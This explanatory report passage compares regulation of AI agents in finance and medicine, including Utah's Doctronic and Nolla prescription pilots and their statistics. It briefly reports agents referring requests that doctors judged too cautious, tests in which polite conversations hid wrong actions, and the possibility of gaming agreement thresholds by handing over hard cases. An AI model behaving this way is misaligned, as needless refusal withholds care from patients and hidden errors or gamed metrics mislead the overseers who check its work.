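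FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, has gone slightly further. Its *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* creates no new requirements, but existing rules still apply, so a firm can break the same rules when its agent recommends an unsuitable investment as when its human adviser does.

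Older consumer laws that don't mention AI also settle some questions of liability. Once Dana has reported her credit card lost, US law doesn't make her pay for a thief's later charges, so if the agent freezes the wrong card, the bank bears that loss.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on two general regimes. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether they do. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive is accountable for each main part of the business. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published in July 2026, forecasts that AI will start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman notes that both regimes will stay as they are, but it expects the FCA to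 clarify how they apply to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice.

A committee of MPs has asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they can answer for harm caused by AI, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). An industry commentator in Retail Banker International makes a similar request, arguing that good outcomes become harder to prove as AI makes more of the decisions. The tests described earlier, in which polite conversations hid wrong actions, support this concern.

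The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has written rules with agents in mind. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists the final text as issued on 7 October 2026, in force a year later, and applicable to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The draft covered oversight, controls throughout a system's life and the skills of the staff responsible, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a framework that MAS developed with banks and technology firms for safeguards that operate while an agent is running. The identity-check block in the simulated bank is one such safeguard.

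### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but the ones that matter most here don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. For systems the Act lists by use, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Those uses also include pricing health insurance and sorting emergency patients by urgency. The date is in 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. An agent that only cancels lost cards probably falls outside the high-risk group.

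Before selling a high-risk system, its provider will have to assess the risks, test and document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but sets no figure for either. The provider must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware that they may rely on it too much. After the sale, the provider must monitor performance and report serious incidents, and an institution that uses the system must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

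The AI Act doesn't settle who compensates an injured person. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective agent won't have to prove that its maker was negligent. They cover injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses, so a customer whose bank's agent sends money to the wrong account won't be able to use them to recover it.

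### Medical devices and decision support in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat disease, unless an exemption applies. A 2016 law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and the software doesn't analyse medical images. A tool that shows Mr. Okafor's doctor his weight, his creatinine and the dosing rule on the apixaban label could be exempt. An agent that renews his apixaban on its own probably couldn't, because no professional reviews the basis for its decision.

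A company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell a medical device that isn't exempt, and the evidence it must provide depends on the device's risk. Once the device is on sale, the company must report deaths and serious injuries linked to it, usually within 30 days of learning about them. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance, which could cover some model updates. The agency's digital health advisers held public meetings on generative AI devices in November 2024 and November 2025.

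Utah's pilots test the line between supporting a doctor's decision and practising medicine. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a claim that one system's assessment "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow", which sounds more like practising medicine. Utah can waive only its own rules, and in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the acne app is a device that needed FDA permission first. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that doesn't settle whether the law requires its permission.

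### Matching duties to measures

The table matches the duties that recur in these regimes to measures an institution could use.

| Duty | Possible measure | Accepted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | Success rate on the institution's own past cases, with rule violations counted by severity | No general one; Utah requires 95% agreement with doctors in its acne pilot |
| Consistency | pass^k and outcome consistency over repeated runs | None |
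| Human oversight | Share of errors the agent hands over, times the share reviewers catch | None; rules specify when people review, not how many errors they must catch |
| Record-keeping | Share of changes a reviewer can trace to a request, an identity check and a source | None for completeness; the EU will require at least six months' storage |
| Incident reporting | Errors found in a random sample, compared with errors reported | Deadlines only, such as 24 hours in Utah's acne pilot |

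Most of the fixed numbers in the last column are deadlines, because deadlines are easy to check. An institution whose agent fails often could still meet all of these deadlines by reporting the serious failures promptly.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, if the agency in charge of that rule agrees, and can extend the waiver twice. Under the first medical agreement, an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

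Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months' results as percentages, which the table converts to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – first or second doctor agreed | 698 |
| Agent passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor considered this appropriate | 193 |
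| – doctor considered it too cautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals on first review, and with 97% after a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. The second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, so the 97% is a lenient figure, like pass@k. If Utah applied the acne pilot's 95% requirement here, Doctronic would pass only if the second review counted.

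Both figures also depend on what the agent found out, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information it had gathered. If the agent never asked Mr. Okafor about aspirin, the doctor could approve his apixaban without knowing he takes both. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, but the state has started an independent review.

The company's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. But Utah's office called caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Any such adjustment would create a new version of the agent, and the first five months' results might not apply to it.

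After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found possible weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Because doctors approved every renewal, the absence of reported harm is evidence about the agent and the doctors together and doesn't show how safe the agent would be without them.

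### Missing medical records

Doctronic's agent can check pharmacy records of the drugs dispensed to a patient. These records would show Mr. Okafor's apixaban but not his recent weight or his creatinine. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the agent should need access to the patient's full medical record.

The office decided against a strict requirement. It pointed out that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that pharmacists already give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and ask those who decline why. Its main safety argument was that the list of permitted drugs already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most.

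The same memorandum weakens this argument by proposing extra safeguards for several drugs that were still on the list. Before each renewal of apixaban, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, planned procedures and new use of aspirin or drugs like ibuprofen, and send any patient who says yes to a doctor. Patients would also need recent laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor. The questions might catch Mr. Okafor's aspirin or Mrs. Lind's ibuprofen, if the patient answers correctly. The laboratory requirement is more dependable because it doesn't rely on what the patient remembers to report.

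Earlier, in April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state kept the pilot running but set up a working group with the board.

It has also changed the conditions for moving to the second phase, in which the agent can send renewals straight to a pharmacy. At first, 250 renewals in total were enough, or little more than one per drug. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If doctors found no errors in a group's 250 renewals, its failure rate would probably be below 1.2%. Under the old rule, a group could have reached the second phase after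 a few cases. Doctronic has also had to drop two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

### What 500 acne patients could show

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its app prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The app can prescribe only certain treatments applied to the skin. Fixed rules, called hard stops, block the request or pass it to a doctor if, for instance, the patient is pregnant or has severe acne.

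The pilot has three stages. The table follows the company's account of them, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The state's account is largely the same.

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
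| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews in the third. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

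Suppose doctors find no wrong prescription among 500 patients. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%. That may well be good enough for a mild acne cream, although 50,000 later patients could receive up to 300 wrong prescriptions.

The same record would be much weaker evidence about unusual patients. Doctors generally avoid prescribing tretinoin, one of the permitted drugs, during pregnancy. If 10 of the 500 patients were pregnant and the app stopped all 10, it could still miss as many as 26% of pregnant patients. Testers could check this faster with thousands of invented applications, and the state plans to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards. But invented applications wouldn't show how often real patients don't mention a pregnancy or don't yet know about it.

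Reviewers can also miss errors. If they noticed only half of the wrong prescriptions, 500 cases with no recorded errors would rule out failure rates above 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

The 95% requirement allows Nolla five disagreements among the first 100 patients, so it doesn't have to reach 500 clean cases. With five disagreements in so few patients, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 11%. Not every disagreement means the app was wrong, since doctors also disagree with one another, as the Doctronic results show. Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations before the pilot, so the requirement isn't very demanding.

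In the third stage, reviewers will see far fewer of the app's mistakes. If it issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but a patient who gets an ineffective cream may stop using it without reporting a problem.

### Who answers for a mistake

Under Utah's pilots, every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even if no doctor saw it before the patient did. Companies need malpractice insurance that covers AI, or enough money to insure themselves, and patients keep their usual right to sue. The state added some of these protections after the first pilot began. In its May review, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and limited claims to $200 or six months of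 fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the denial and lifting the limit for renewals. Companies in the pilots may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

It is less clear who would pay in practice. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts haven't settled whether the company behind the AI shares that responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. A doctor whose name is on thousands of automatic renewals could therefore carry much of the legal risk without having seen the cases.

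Few public rulings deal with mistakes by agents in banks or clinics, and the clearest related ruling involves an airline. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same defence would probably fail for a bank too.

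The Texas attorney general settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, which the attorney general's investigation found was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. By the rule of three, supporting such a claim would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe hallucinations.

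### Gaps in incident records

A lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds after a wrong renewal will probably go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the drug. The FDA's reporting deadlines also start only when the manufacturer learns of an injury.

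Underreporting can greatly weaken a reassuring result. If only one in five harmed patients told the company, an absence of reports from 500 patients would rule out only harm rates above 3%, compared with 0.6% if every harmed patient reported. Banks have a similar problem, since customers may not notice a wrong fee, and a bank that refunds one privately creates no public record.

Lawsuits are also a poor count of errors. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure covers every industry and doesn't include the number of sessions that went wrong or the total number of sessions.

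### Fixed thresholds or judgement by risk

A fixed threshold gives regulators a clear reason to stop a pilot and makes it harder for a company to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% show how much the choice of measure can matter. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for common standards similar to those for licensing doctors, according to TechTarget. Institutions could benefit too, because a bank told only to deliver good outcomes can't tell when it has tested enough.

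The same failure rate can cause very different amounts of harm in different uses, which is a reason to judge each use separately. A 0.6% error rate might be acceptable for acne creams but not for the blood thinner apixaban. Companies can also meet a threshold without making the agent safer, for instance by having it hand over every difficult case, which raises agreement on the rest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judges uses by their risk, asking for more evidence when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. But under this approach an institution can call almost any result acceptable, and outsiders have little to check that judgment against.

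Regulators could fix the method of measurement and let the required success rate vary with the harm. They could specify who reviews the cases, whether a second opinion can overturn the first, and how certain the result has to be. Suppose a bank with 10,000 requests a day could accept no more than one irreversible wrong payment a month, or one in 300,000 requests. To show that it meets this limit, the bank would need to test about 900,000 requests without such an error. This would take three months of its entire traffic, with someone checking every case and no change to the model. For payments like these, a regulator would do better to require a block in the software than a success rate that is so hard to demonstrate.
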